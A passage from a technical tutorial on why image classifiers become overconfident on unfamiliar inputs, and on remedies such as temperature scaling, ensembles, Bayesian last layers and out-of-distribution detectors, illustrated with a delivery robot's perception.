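Now multiply an input x by a growing number α. The points αx form a ray that starts at the origin, which is an all-black image if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can never re-enter it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on, the logit of class k exceeds that of class j by

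α(vₖ − vⱼ)·x + (aₖ − aⱼ),

where vₖ and vⱼ are rows of the matrix. If one class has the largest v·x, its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α, and its softmax probability tends to 1.

The theorem requires that no region's matrix have two identical rows. Two classes can then tie for the lead only along a set of directions of measure zero, so the result holds for almost every ray. The proof does not use the training data, so an untrained network with random weights would behave in the same way. "Far from the training data" here means far from the origin.

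Suppose there are two classes and, along some ray from the origin, the logit gap is r/2 at distance r. The confidence is then 1/(1 + e^(−r/2)), which is 0.993 at r = 10 and 0.99995 at r = 20. Dividing all logits by a fixed temperature only delays this rise. A temperature of 2, for example, halves the gap, so the confidence reaches 0.993 at r = 20 instead of r = 10, but it still tends to 1 as r grows.

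Other classifiers behave differently. A radial basis function network computes each logit from the distances between the input and stored training points x₁, …, x_N:

fₖ(x) = Σₗ αₖₗ exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²).

Every term vanishes as the input moves away, so the logits become equal and the confidence falls to 1/K, where K is the number of classes. If the gap between two classes is 10·exp(−0.05r²), with r now the distance to the training points, the confidence is 0.95 at a distance of 5 and 0.52 at 10. Hein and colleagues proved that every class probability is within ε of 1/K once the squared distance to the nearest training point reaches

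(1/γ) · ln( α / ln(1 + Kε) ),

where α measures how much the weights differ between classes. They called it a very important open problem to find neural networks with a similar property.

### From scaled inputs to camera images

Experiments confirm the theorem's prediction. Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of random-noise images until the network was 99.9% confident. Every image reached that level, and for a network trained on CIFAR-10 the median factor needed was only 8.1. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) started from CIFAR-100 photographs and moved away from them in random directions. Nearly all the CIFAR-10 networks they tested approached full confidence.

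One of the exceptions was GOOD, a network trained to have guaranteed low confidence around outlier images. Far from the training data, the inputs to all the units in its last hidden layer were negative, so those units output zero and the logits stopped changing. The matrix that maps the input to the logits then has only zero rows, which breaks the theorem's condition that no two rows be identical. Hein and colleagues had thought this hardly imaginable in a normally trained network, but GOOD was trained very differently. It is not guaranteed to stay unconfident in every direction.

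The theorem's greater limitation for robotics is that pixel values are bounded. A camera's values run from 0 to 255, usually rescaled to between 0 and 1, so no image lies arbitrarily far along a ray and the theorem does not directly apply. Hein and colleagues also clipped their scaled noise back to the valid range. Ordinary networks still assigned more than 95% confidence to between 98.7% and 99.9% of the clipped images, depending on the dataset. Valid images can therefore trigger the problem, but these images are unusual, because scaling noise by 8.1 and clipping it leaves about 88% of the colour values at their maximum.

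More natural changes often have the opposite effect. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on shifts such as added noise, or sketches in place of photographs. As the test data became less like the training data, the predictions moved closer to a constant, roughly the one that would minimize the training loss if the network ignored its input. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, that constant is the set of class frequencies in the training data, which usually means low confidence.

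"Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably" attributes the drift toward a constant prediction to shrinking features. In the later layers, unfamiliar inputs were less aligned with the directions the weights respond to, so the signal shrank from layer to layer and the constant bias terms dominated the output. Multiplying the pixel values makes the features larger instead, so this result is compatible with the finding that scaling up an input can make a network more confident.

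A robot builder can't rely on this drift toward a constant answer. It is only an average trend, it fails on images altered to fool the network, and Kang and colleagues do not know exactly when to expect it. It can also be weak. In Hein and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 0.95 on its own test images and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, which show none of its classes. In segmentation, the constant answer may not be the cautious one. If road is the most common class, at 40% of the training pixels, a network that falls back on class frequencies will label an unfamiliar surface as road, although with a confidence of only 0.4.

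### Feature collapse

A network can also be confident about an unfamiliar image whose features are of ordinary size. If feature collapse causes its earlier layers to turn a patch of wet clay into the same features as a patch of asphalt, the last layer must give both the same logits and therefore the same confidence. Feature collapse doesn't require extreme pixel values, so it is a more plausible explanation than the ReLU theorem for the network's confidence about the clay.

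The distance measure used in a radial basis function network works poorly on raw images, because a small camera movement changes almost every pixel. Researchers therefore measure distance or density in a neural network's feature space instead. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) explains that this may fail because the network can map unfamiliar inputs to the same region of that space as familiar ones.

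van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, illustrated the problem with two clusters of points in a plane, one per class. An unconstrained network squeezed the whole plane almost onto a line. A marked point that had been far from both clusters landed on top of one of them. A classifier has little reason to avoid this, since it only needs the differences that separate its classes. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) relates feature collapse to neural collapse, in which the variation among features of the same class vanishes.

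The usual remedy is a bi-Lipschitz constraint, which keeps distances between features roughly in proportion to distances between inputs:

K_L · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ K_U · d(x₁, x₂).

The lower bound stops the network from merging different inputs, and the upper bound stops small changes in the input from causing large jumps. van Amersfoort and colleagues approximated the constraint with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and spectral normalization, which limits how much a layer can stretch its input. They fed the resulting features to a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. They trained on CIFAR-10 and used house numbers as the unfamiliar images. With one training method, the AUROC for telling the two datasets apart was 0.498 without the constraint, no better than chance, and 0.959 with it. With another method,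 the constraint raised the AUROC from 0.876 to 0.958.

Those comparisons also changed the network, from a VGG-19 without residual connections to a wide ResNet, so they can't show how much spectral normalization contributed. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) attributes most of the protection to residual connections. It also found that training a network to reconstruct its input did not prevent collapse. Keeping more information can also hurt performance: in one of its experiments, an architecture that had to encode colour did worse on coloured digits after training on ordinary MNIST, a set of grey handwritten digits.

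The constraint also usually refers to distance between pixels, but robot builders care about differences in meaning. A change of lighting can alter more pixels than a child stepping into the road. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) calls for features that keep apart inputs with different meanings. It also suggests a direct test, which covers only properties that someone has thought to check. The engineer removes all examples of one such property from the training data, retrains the network and checks where the removed examples land among the features. For the delivery robot, that could mean withholding every image of clay.

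### Transformers and layer normalization

The ReLU theorem doesn't cover transformers, because their attention layers multiply features by one another, so the network is not piecewise affine. Transformers also use layer normalization, which subtracts the mean from the feature vector at each position and divides the result by its standard deviation. Apart from a fixed rescaling that the network learns, a vector of d features then has a length of at most √d, however extreme the input. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that all later layers, including the logits, therefore stay bounded too, so the confidence can't get arbitrarily close to 1.

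Batch normalization, which is common in convolutional networks, does not protect a network from extreme inputs. After training, it subtracts a fixed mean and divides by a fixed standard deviation, both stored during training, so an extreme input remains extreme.

Bounded logits can still produce very high confidence. With 768 features, the normalized vector has a length of up to 27.7. If the weight vectors of two classes differ by a vector of length 0.5, the logit gap can reach 13.9, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.999999. Normalization also does not undo feature collapse, because it maps identical feature vectors to identical outputs.

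Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved a related result for networks that predict a number instead of a class. The proof covers infinitely wide, fully connected networks trained to convergence. Without layer normalization, some training sets make the average output grow without limit far from the training data. With one normalization layer anywhere in the network, the average output stays bounded for every training set. The bound depends on how gradient descent chooses the weights, since no single bound holds for all the weights that fit the training data equally well. In an experiment with ordinary networks, tested on proteins larger than those in training, layer normalization raised the share of variance explained from 0.31 to 0.50. Ziomek and colleagues stress that a bounded prediction can still be wrong.

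There is less evidence on how transformers behave on unfamiliar images. Kang and colleagues also found the drift towards a constant answer in a transformer, but it was DistilBERT, a small language model, and all their image networks were convolutional.

### Training for low confidence on noise

Hein and colleagues proposed two training methods that lower a network's confidence on images that are clearly not photographs. One, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), fills half of each training batch with noise, made by scrambling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels at random and then blurring the result. The loss is the usual cross-entropy on the real images plus the logarithm of the highest class probability on the noise. The second term is lowest when all classes are equally probable.

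For each noise image, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET) also searches for the version on which the network is most confident, changing no pixel value by more than 0.3. It then trains the network to be less confident on that version. The training therefore covers images near each noise image as well as the noise image itself. The table gives the mean confidence that Hein and colleagues reported for three networks trained on CIFAR-10.

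| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Photographs of classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |

Both methods reduced confidence on plain noise to the minimum possible with ten classes, and neither raised the test error. Confidence on house numbers also fell. But neither method improved results on CIFAR-100 or the classroom images, which look more like the training images. The AUROC for CIFAR-100 was 0.856 with ordinary training and 0.852 with ACET. A robot's unfamiliar images are photographs of streets, which resemble CIFAR-100 and the classroom images far more than they resemble noise, so the natural next step is to train with real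 outlier photographs.

The theorem also applies to networks trained with ACET, because they still consist of ReLU units. ACET raised the median factor needed for 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 but left it at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. Meinke and colleagues later trained a network with ACET, using photographs in place of noise, and attacked it with pixel changes of at most 0.01. The attack reduced the network's AUROC on house numbers from 0.993 to 0.046, so almost every altered house number received higher confidence than a typical familiar image.

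### An extra class that wins far away

Changing the architecture can remove the problem that the theorem describes. Rashid and colleagues added one class for unfamiliar inputs, with the logit

z = w·G(x)² + b,

where G(x) is the vector of features before the last layer, the square applies to each feature separately, and all the weights in w are positive. The ordinary logits grow in proportion to the features and this one grows with their square, so it must eventually overtake them. They proved that no ordinary class can approach a probability of 1 far away, and that in a ReLU network the extra class wins along almost every ray.

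The guarantee does not specify how far away this happens. Suppose that at distance r along the earlier ray, the logits are 0.5r for the leading class, 0 for the other class and 0.01r² for the extra class. At a distance of 20, the leading class still has a probability of 0.997. The extra class becomes as probable as the leading class at a distance of 50, and its probability reaches 0.998 at 60.

Rashid and colleagues trained the extra class on 300,000 assorted photographs. They measured FPR95, the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. For all five training sets, an ordinary network accepted at least 99.4% of noise inputs scaled up by a factor of 10,000, and theirs accepted none. For CIFAR-10, the average FPR95 on six more realistic test sets, two of them still noise, fell from 51.1% to 6.0%. A plain "none of these" class without the squared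 features did just as well on those sets, at 5.7%, but was unreliable on the scaled noise. The squared features thus solve the overconfidence far from the training data, while the photographs account for the gain on realistic images.

Meinke and colleagues obtained a stronger limit with a second, smaller network that estimates the probability q that an image is familiar. The final probability of each class is a mixture,

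q · p(class) + (1 − q)/K.

Forcing the weights in the smaller network's last layer to be negative ensures that larger features always lower q. Far from the training data, q tends to 0 and the confidence to 1/K, except in directions where the smaller network's features stop growing. A search for such directions found none. The method's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.99%, compared with 95.01% for an ordinary network.

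### A Bayesian last layer

The last remedy leaves the trained network as it is and changes how it computes confidence. Training yields a single value for each weight, although other values would fit the data almost as well. A Bayesian last layer replaces the single values by a Gaussian distribution and averages the predictions over it. The Laplace approximation centres the Gaussian on the trained weights μ and takes its covariance Σ from the curvature of the loss. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analysed the case of two classes, where the logit gap for features φ becomes approximately

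z = μ·φ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ).

Far from the training data, the numerator and denominator of z both grow in proportion to the features, so z levels off and the confidence stays below 1. The predicted class doesn't change, because z has the same sign as μ·φ.

Confidence can still be high far from the training data. On the ray where the gap is half the distance, suppose the gap's standard deviation is a quarter of the distance. The confidence is then 0.94 at distance 10 and 0.95 at 20, and it tends to 0.96. If the standard deviation equals the distance, the limit is 0.69. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) notes that Bayesian networks can still be overconfident far from the data, though less so than ordinary ones, and adds infinitely many features to the model to correct this.

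Kristiadi and colleagues tested the method on pairs of easily confused classes. For a CIFAR-10 pair, mean confidence on noise scaled up 100 times was 98.9% for the ordinary network, 97.6% after temperature scaling and 50.6% with the Bayesian last layer. But confidence on familiar test images also fell, from 96.3% to 76.4%. They had set the width of the Gaussian using noise images, which makes good results on noise more likely.

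The theorem covers only two-class problems, and results with more classes were uneven. With all ten CIFAR-10 classes, confidence on noise scaled up 2,000 times fell from 98.7% to 17.4%. With the ten digits of MNIST, it fell only from 100% to 99.9%. A Bayesian treatment of every layer lowered the MNIST figure to 55.6%, but on CIFAR-10 that version took 151 seconds to process the test set, compared with 1.7 seconds for the last-layer version and 1.2 for the ordinary network. On real photographs, the last-layer method helped only slightly, raising the CIFAR-10 network's AUROC from 0.958 to 0.964 on house numbers and from 0.919 to 0.927 on the LSUN collection of scenes.

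## Recalibration and ensembles when conditions change

An engineer can often correct an overconfident network after training without changing its weights. The simplest correction, temperature scaling, works well on images like those used to fit it, but much less well after a change of weather, camera or city. Averaging the outputs of several networks usually works better after such a change, but it takes more computation and does not help with a mistake that all the networks make.

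### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all logits by one number T, the temperature. Guo and colleagues proposed it as a calibration method in their 2017 paper on overconfidence. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the network as usual and freeze its weights.
2. Run it on labelled images that it did not see in training, and store the logits z.
3. Find the T that gives the lowest average log loss, −ln p_y, on these images, with the probabilities p now computed as softmax(z/T).
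4. In use, divide the logits of every new image by this T before the softmax.

A temperature above 1 spreads the probability more evenly over the classes, and one below 1 concentrates it. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted classes and the accuracy do not change. Finding T takes a fraction of a second.

Consider again the two-class network that labels 90% of its test images correctly, always with a margin of 8 between the logits. Its confidence is 0.9997. After division by T, the log loss on held-out images is

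ln(1 + e^(−8/T)) + 0.1 · 8/T,

which is lowest when 8/T = ln 9. This gives T ≈ 3.6 and a confidence of 0.90, equal to the accuracy. The engineer can't use the training images for this step, because the network makes no mistakes on them and the fit would push T towards zero.

On familiar images, the method lowered the ECE of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 0.165 to 0.013, and that of a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet from 0.055 to 0.019. Guo and colleagues also tried a separate factor for each class, but the fitted factors were almost equal. A full matrix of factors overfitted the held-out images and raised the CIFAR-100 network's ECE to 0.255. Overconfidence on familiar images thus seems to come mostly from logits that are too large by a common factor. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025) warn in *h-calibration* that fitting by log loss can leave some miscalibration because the fit can follow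 chance patterns in a finite dataset. This risk is greater for methods with many parameters than for those with one.

When segmentation uses a single temperature T for all classes, road, sky and buildings largely determine its value because they supply most of the pixels. A value that suits them can leave predictions for a rare class, such as people, badly overconfident.

Guo and colleagues assume that the training, held-out and test images all come from the same distribution. Suppose heavy rain cuts the accuracy of the two-class network from 90% to 60% while the margins stay at 8. The temperature T is still 3.6 and the confidence is still 0.90, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.30. The correct temperature would be 19.7, but the engineer could find it only with labelled images from the rain. Scaling still helps a little, because without it the gap would be 0.40.

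Poor images often reduce the margins as well as the accuracy. If the rain halved the margins to 4, the confidence would drop to 0.75 and the gap would be 0.15. How well a fixed temperature works in new conditions therefore depends on whether the margins shrink as fast as the accuracy falls, which the fitting procedure does not ensure.

### Averaging several predictions

Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run each image through the network several times with different units switched off, and average the resulting probabilities. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, gave a theoretical reason for this by interpreting dropout training as approximate Bayesian inference. Under this interpretation, each pass acts as a sample from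 the many networks that would fit the training data.

A deep ensemble consists of several complete networks. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, start each network from different random weights and show it the same training images in a different random order. With M networks, the probability of class k is the plain average

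p(k) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(k),

and they recommend M = 5 as a default. They also tried training each network on its own random resample of the data, but this made the results worse. Such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct images, and deep networks do better with more data.

Suppose five networks each label the clay pixel with a confidence of 0.98 and split the remaining 0.02 equally between the other two classes. If three label it road and two label it pavement, the average confidences are 0.592 for road, 0.398 for pavement and 0.010 for grass. The drop from 0.98 to 0.592 could warn the planner. If all five label it road, the average confidence for road stays at 0.98.

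When an ensemble averages its networks' predicted probabilities, its confidence (the largest averaged probability) can't exceed the average confidence of its members. The ensemble is usually also more accurate than its members, and both effects reduce overconfidence.

The average does not show whether the individual networks gave similar outputs. Five networks that all gave 0.592 to road and 0.398 to pavement would produce the same ensemble output as the split vote. In that case, the image is consistently ambiguous between two known classes. In the split vote, the answer depends on the random starting weights, which suggests that the training data did not determine it. Engineers can separate the two cases by also recording how much the outputs vary between networks or passes.

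### A test on corrupted images

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested on a large scale whether calibration survives distribution shift. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, then altered the test images in 16 ways, such as blur and noise, at five intensities each. For temperature scaling, they fitted the temperature on unaltered held-out images. They used 128 passes for dropout and ten networks in each ensemble. They also tested models on text, bacterial DNA and Criteo, a dataset of 37 million online advertisements, where they simulated shift by randomly replacing some of the category entries.

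The table gives the median ECE over the altered versions of three datasets, followed by the upper quartile.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Criteo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.097 / 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.113 / 0.149 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.043 / 0.109 | 0.085 / 0.116 |
| Dropout before the last layer only | 0.136 / 0.292 | 0.071 / 0.123 | 0.100 / 0.136 |
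| Ensemble | 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.032 / 0.053 | 0.100 / 0.141 |

Temperature scaling improved on the single network for both sets of images, and with mild alterations it was about as good as the other methods. As the alterations got stronger, its ECE rose steeply, while the ensemble's rose much less, especially on ImageNet. Ensembles also had the highest accuracy on altered images. A larger number of weights doesn't explain their advantage, because single networks with twice as many filters did no better than the originals under medium or strong shift.

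On the advertising data, temperature scaling made calibration slightly worse. The ensemble had no advantage in ECE either, though it had the best Brier score over most of the range of shifts. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the one-hot label, so it depends on accuracy as well as calibration. Ovadia and colleagues ranked ensembles first based on several measures and datasets, so a builder who looks only at ECE should expect exceptions like this one.

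On CIFAR-10, applying dropout only before the last layer did slightly worse than the single network, and a variational version of the Bayesian last layer did not improve on it either. Unlike full dropout, these methods leave the features fixed, so they can't represent uncertainty about them. Another Bayesian method, which learns a distribution for the weights throughout the network, did best on handwritten digits but was hard to train on ImageNet, so good results on digits are weak evidence of how a method will perform on street scenes.

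None of the methods solved the problem of unknown classes. In the DNA test, the networks learned ten classes of bacteria and then received sequences from those ten and 60 others. Even for the best method, fewer than 65% of predictions with at least 0.9 confidence were correct.

Better calibration also takes more time and memory. An ensemble of five needs about five times the computation and storage of one network, although Ovadia and colleagues found that five members gave most of the benefit. Dropout needs only one set of weights but several passes. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich, 2026) reports that a segmentation network processing street images on a data-centre graphics card took 59 milliseconds for one ordinary prediction and 656 for ten dropout passes. A car at 50 km/h travels 0.8 metres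 in the first interval and 9 metres in the second.

### Errors that all members share

An ensemble lowers its confidence only where its members disagree, and random starting weights create only limited disagreement. The members share the same training images, labels and loss, and usually the same architecture. If flat ground ahead of the vehicle is always road in the training images, they can all learn to label such ground as road, whatever their starting weights. The ensemble's average prediction for the clay pixel is then as confident as any single network's.

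The benefit of an ensemble depends heavily on how correlated its members' errors are. Suppose each of five networks mislabels 10% of the pixels in an image of two million. All five would be wrong together on about 20 pixels if their errors were independent, and on 200,000 if their errors coincided completely. Real ensembles lie between these extremes. Making members more different helps only if they stay accurate. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues cite an analysis of random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees, where the bound on the error depends on both the strength of the individual trees and the correlation between them.

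Ensembles can take less computation if their members share part of the network as well as the training data. Landgraf and colleagues tested a sub-ensemble, in which one encoder turns the image into features and ten separate decoders turn those features into labels. It took 315 milliseconds per image, about half as long as dropout. But if feature collapse makes the shared encoder produce the same features for clay and asphalt, every decoder receives the same input for both, and averaging their outputs can't make confidence lower on clay than on asphalt. Dropout applied only after the collapsed layer has the same limitation.

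Landgraf and colleagues compared a single network, dropout, the sub-ensemble and two other methods on example images from Cityscapes. All five mislabelled largely the same regions, but the sub-ensemble's uncertainty matched those regions best. Its decoders can all give a pixel the same wrong label and still differ in how strongly they favour it. These were familiar street scenes, so the results do not show how much the decoders would still disagree on an unfamiliar surface.

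### Evidential learning

Evidential learning tries to get a measure of unfamiliarity from one pass through one network. The method of Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replaces the softmax with outputs eₖ that are zero or positive and represent the evidence for each class. For K classes,

αₖ = eₖ + 1, S = Σₖ αₖ, pₖ = αₖ/S, u = K/S.

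The values αₖ define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. Its mean gives the class probabilities pₖ, and u is 1 when there is no evidence and approaches 0 as the total evidence grows.

In the clay example, which has three classes, evidence of 40 for road and none for the others gives S = 43, a probability of 0.95 for road and u = 0.07. Evidence of 20 each for road and pavement gives each a probability of 0.49 and the same u. With no evidence at all, each class has a probability of one third and u is 1. Like the variation between ensemble members, u can distinguish an ambiguous pixel from an unfamiliar one, which softmax confidence alone cannot do.

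For each training example, the main part of the loss is

Σₖ [ (yₖ − pₖ)² + pₖ(1 − pₖ)/(S + 1) ].

The first term penalizes wrong probabilities, and the second penalizes a wide Dirichlet distribution. Another term penalizes evidence for the wrong classes. Its weight rises from zero to one over the first ten epochs to keep the network from converging too early to zero evidence for difficult examples.

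Sensoy and colleagues illustrated the intended behaviour by rotating a handwritten 1. With high confidence, an ordinary network labelled it a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and a 5 between 110 and 130. The evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply from about 50 degrees.

*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes high uncertainty away from the training data as an intended effect of the Dirichlet distribution and the added penalty. But the loss is computed only on training images, so it cannot directly require low evidence for clay. Feature collapse can still lead the network to assign clay as much evidence as asphalt, and a ReLU network's outputs can grow far from the training data, which can push the uncertainty u towards zero. Landgraf and colleagues tested an evidential network against other methods on street images with artificial rain and fog, and it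 was both the least accurate and the worst calibrated.

### Tests with natural shifts

Artificial blur and noise may be a poor guide to the changes a robot meets. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with more natural shifts. Four tasks used everyday images. Two of these changed the subtypes within each class, one used wildlife cameras at new locations, and one tested models on drawings, paintings and clip art instead of photographs. The other four tasks were medical, with changes such as new mammography scanners, different patient populations for chest X-rays and eye images, and different stains on tissue slides. The classes stayed the same in all eight tasks.

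Roschewitz and colleagues combined five training losses with ten ways of correcting confidence after training. Some networks, in six architectures, started from random weights. Others were foundation models, which their developers had pretrained on very large image collections and which Roschewitz and colleagues fine-tuned for each task. The fine-tuned models were better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch, whichever correction was used. A pretrained Vision Transformer was also better calibrated than one of the same size trained from scratch, so size does not explain the difference. This supports the suggestion by Tan and colleagues that pretraining was why transformers were well calibrated in the study by Minderer and colleagues.

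Changing the loss mattered mainly when the network was not recalibrated afterward. Without recalibration, label smoothing combined with entropy regularization, which rewards spreading probability over the classes, gave the best-calibrated confidence. Among networks trained from scratch, this combination had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, and on two of them its ECE was half that of plain cross-entropy. After recalibration, no loss was consistently better than cross-entropy.

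Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the images used for recalibration, about one for every ten labelled held-out images. They labelled each photograph with equal probability for every class and then fitted the temperature as usual. In the most surprising result, this improved calibration under shift for single networks on all eight tasks, even for medical images that look nothing like the textures. Once the other methods also used the textures, a more elaborate method designed for shift had no significant advantage over plain temperature scaling.

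The two-class network shows why unrelated pictures can help. Suppose the textures also produce margins of 8. With one texture for every ten ordinary images, the loss is lowest at T ≈ 4.3, and the confidence is 0.86 instead of 0.90. If rain cuts accuracy to 60%, confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.26 instead of 0.30. On familiar images, however, the network is now underconfident by 0.04. With a single temperature, the textures can only lower confidence on all images, which doesn't help the network distinguish rainy images from dry ones.

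Roschewitz and colleagues found this trade-off on several tasks, where better calibration under shift came with worse calibration on familiar images. A robot builder would have to weigh the needless stops that too little confidence causes on ordinary streets against the collisions that too much confidence may cause in rain.

Each ensemble in the study combined three trained models chosen at random. Ensembles were better calibrated under shift than single models, whichever correction method was used, and ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models were the best overall. Applying temperature scaling to each member before averaging gave better calibration under shift, while scaling the averaged output gave better calibration on familiar images for most tasks.

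The limit on an ensemble's confidence is a likely explanation. Suppose each member is 90% accurate on familiar images, with a confidence of 0.90. After averaging, the ensemble might be 92% accurate with a confidence of 0.87. This underconfidence of 0.05 leaves a buffer when shift reduces accuracy, but scaling after averaging raises the confidence to 0.92 and removes the buffer.

Adding texture photographs often made the ensembles' calibration worse, both on familiar images and under shift. This fits the same explanation, since averaging had already lowered their confidence and the textures lowered it further. Methods that each improve calibration alone can overcorrect when combined, so a builder needs to test the complete system. These experiments also covered only average confidence in whole-image classification.

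### Temperatures that depend on the input

A single temperature cannot be right for both dry and rainy streets. Engineers can fit it on artificially degraded images, but this prepares the network only for shifts that resemble the degradation, and it generally worsens calibration on clean images. Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, instead compute a temperature for each image from its distance to the training data. Their density-aware calibration divides the logits by

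S(x) = w₀ + Σₗ wₗ sₗ(x),

where sₗ(x) is the distance, measured among the features of layer l, from image x to its k-th nearest training image. For CIFAR-10, k is 50. They normalize the feature vectors first and fit the weights by squared error on familiar held-out images. The distance weights must be positive, so a more distant image always gets a higher temperature and a less confident prediction. The predicted class stays the same, and engineers can apply ordinary temperature scaling or another correction afterwards.

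Suppose only one layer counts and S = 1.6 + 4s. A familiar image of the two-class network, at a distance of 0.5, gets a temperature of 3.6 and a confidence of 0.90. A rainy image at a distance of 1.2 gets a temperature of 6.4 and a confidence of 0.78. If the accuracy in the rain is 60%, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.18 instead of 0.30. The correction is limited because vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so the temperature can't exceed 9.6 and, with a margin of 8, the confidence can't fall below 0.70.

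Tomani and colleagues tested the method on artificially altered images and averaged the ECE over all severities, including unaltered images. Adding the method to temperature scaling lowered the ECE of a VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 from 0.115 to 0.065, and that of a large pretrained ResNet on ImageNet from 0.072 to 0.044. The ECE of another ImageNet network, Xception, hardly changed. A Vision Transformer had an ECE of 0.038 with no correction, 0.042 after temperature scaling and 0.038 when the method was added, so the distance information only reversed the increase caused by the fixed temperature. Combined with a more flexible version of temperature scaling, the method lowered the transformer's ECE to 0.033.

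Density-aware calibration improved the detection of unknown classes only slightly. Tomani and colleagues tested an ImageNet network on pictures from 200 classes outside its label set. With temperature scaling alone, the network's confidence separated these from pictures of known classes with an AUROC of 0.849. Adding density-aware calibration raised the AUROC to 0.855.

Density-aware calibration assumes that unfamiliar images lie far from the training images in at least some layers, although Tomani and colleagues describe it as free of assumptions about the kind of shift. Using earlier layers gives it some protection if only the later ones place unfamiliar images near the training images. It also assumes that the relation between distance and error on familiar images still holds at distances the held-out data do not cover. In Roschewitz and colleagues' study of natural shifts, the method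 improved calibration substantially on images from new mammography scanners, made little difference on several tasks, and worsened calibration for some methods on tissue slides with unfamiliar staining.

Energy-based scaling, the more elaborate method that lost its advantage once all methods used textures, also sets a temperature for each image. It uses the energy −ln Σₖ exp(zₖ), which is lower when the logits zₖ are large. The method lowers the temperature when an image's energy is typical of correct held-out predictions and raises it when the energy is typical of wrong ones or textures. This requires no search through the training images, but it works only if the size of the logits differs between right and wrong answers.

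## How confidence-based detectors miss unfamiliar inputs

Recalibration corrects a network's average confidence. To detect an unfamiliar surface, a robot needs lower confidence on that surface than on familiar ones. Recalibration does not necessarily improve this ranking, and some methods that improve calibration make confidence less useful for detecting errors.

### The confidence detector

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the simplest detector, which uses the confidence and nothing else. A robot builder would set it up in three steps:

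1. Run the trained network on familiar images that it did not see in training, and record its confidence.
2. Choose a threshold, such as the value that 95% of these confidences exceed.
3. In use, flag every input whose confidence falls below the threshold.

According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), this work introduced the term "out-of-distribution detection", and the baseline was still not easy to beat five years later.

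On familiar images, confidence separated correct from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.97 for handwritten digits (MNIST), 0.93 for CIFAR-10 and 0.87 for CIFAR-100. The table gives some of Hendrycks and Gimpel's results for unfamiliar inputs.

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Mean confidence on unfamiliar data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 0.56 | 0.91 |
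| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Handwritten digits | Printed letters | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Newspaper text | Weblogs | 0.93 | 0.61 |

The digit classifier had an average confidence of 0.91 on pure noise, which makes no sense as a probability of being correct. The detector still worked fairly well because real digits usually got even higher confidence. The weblog result is more worrying for robotics. The classifier in that test labelled each word's part of speech, and Hendrycks and Gimpel note that the weblogs were unusually close to its training text. Images of streets in a new city are also close to a robot's training images, much closer than noise is to digits.

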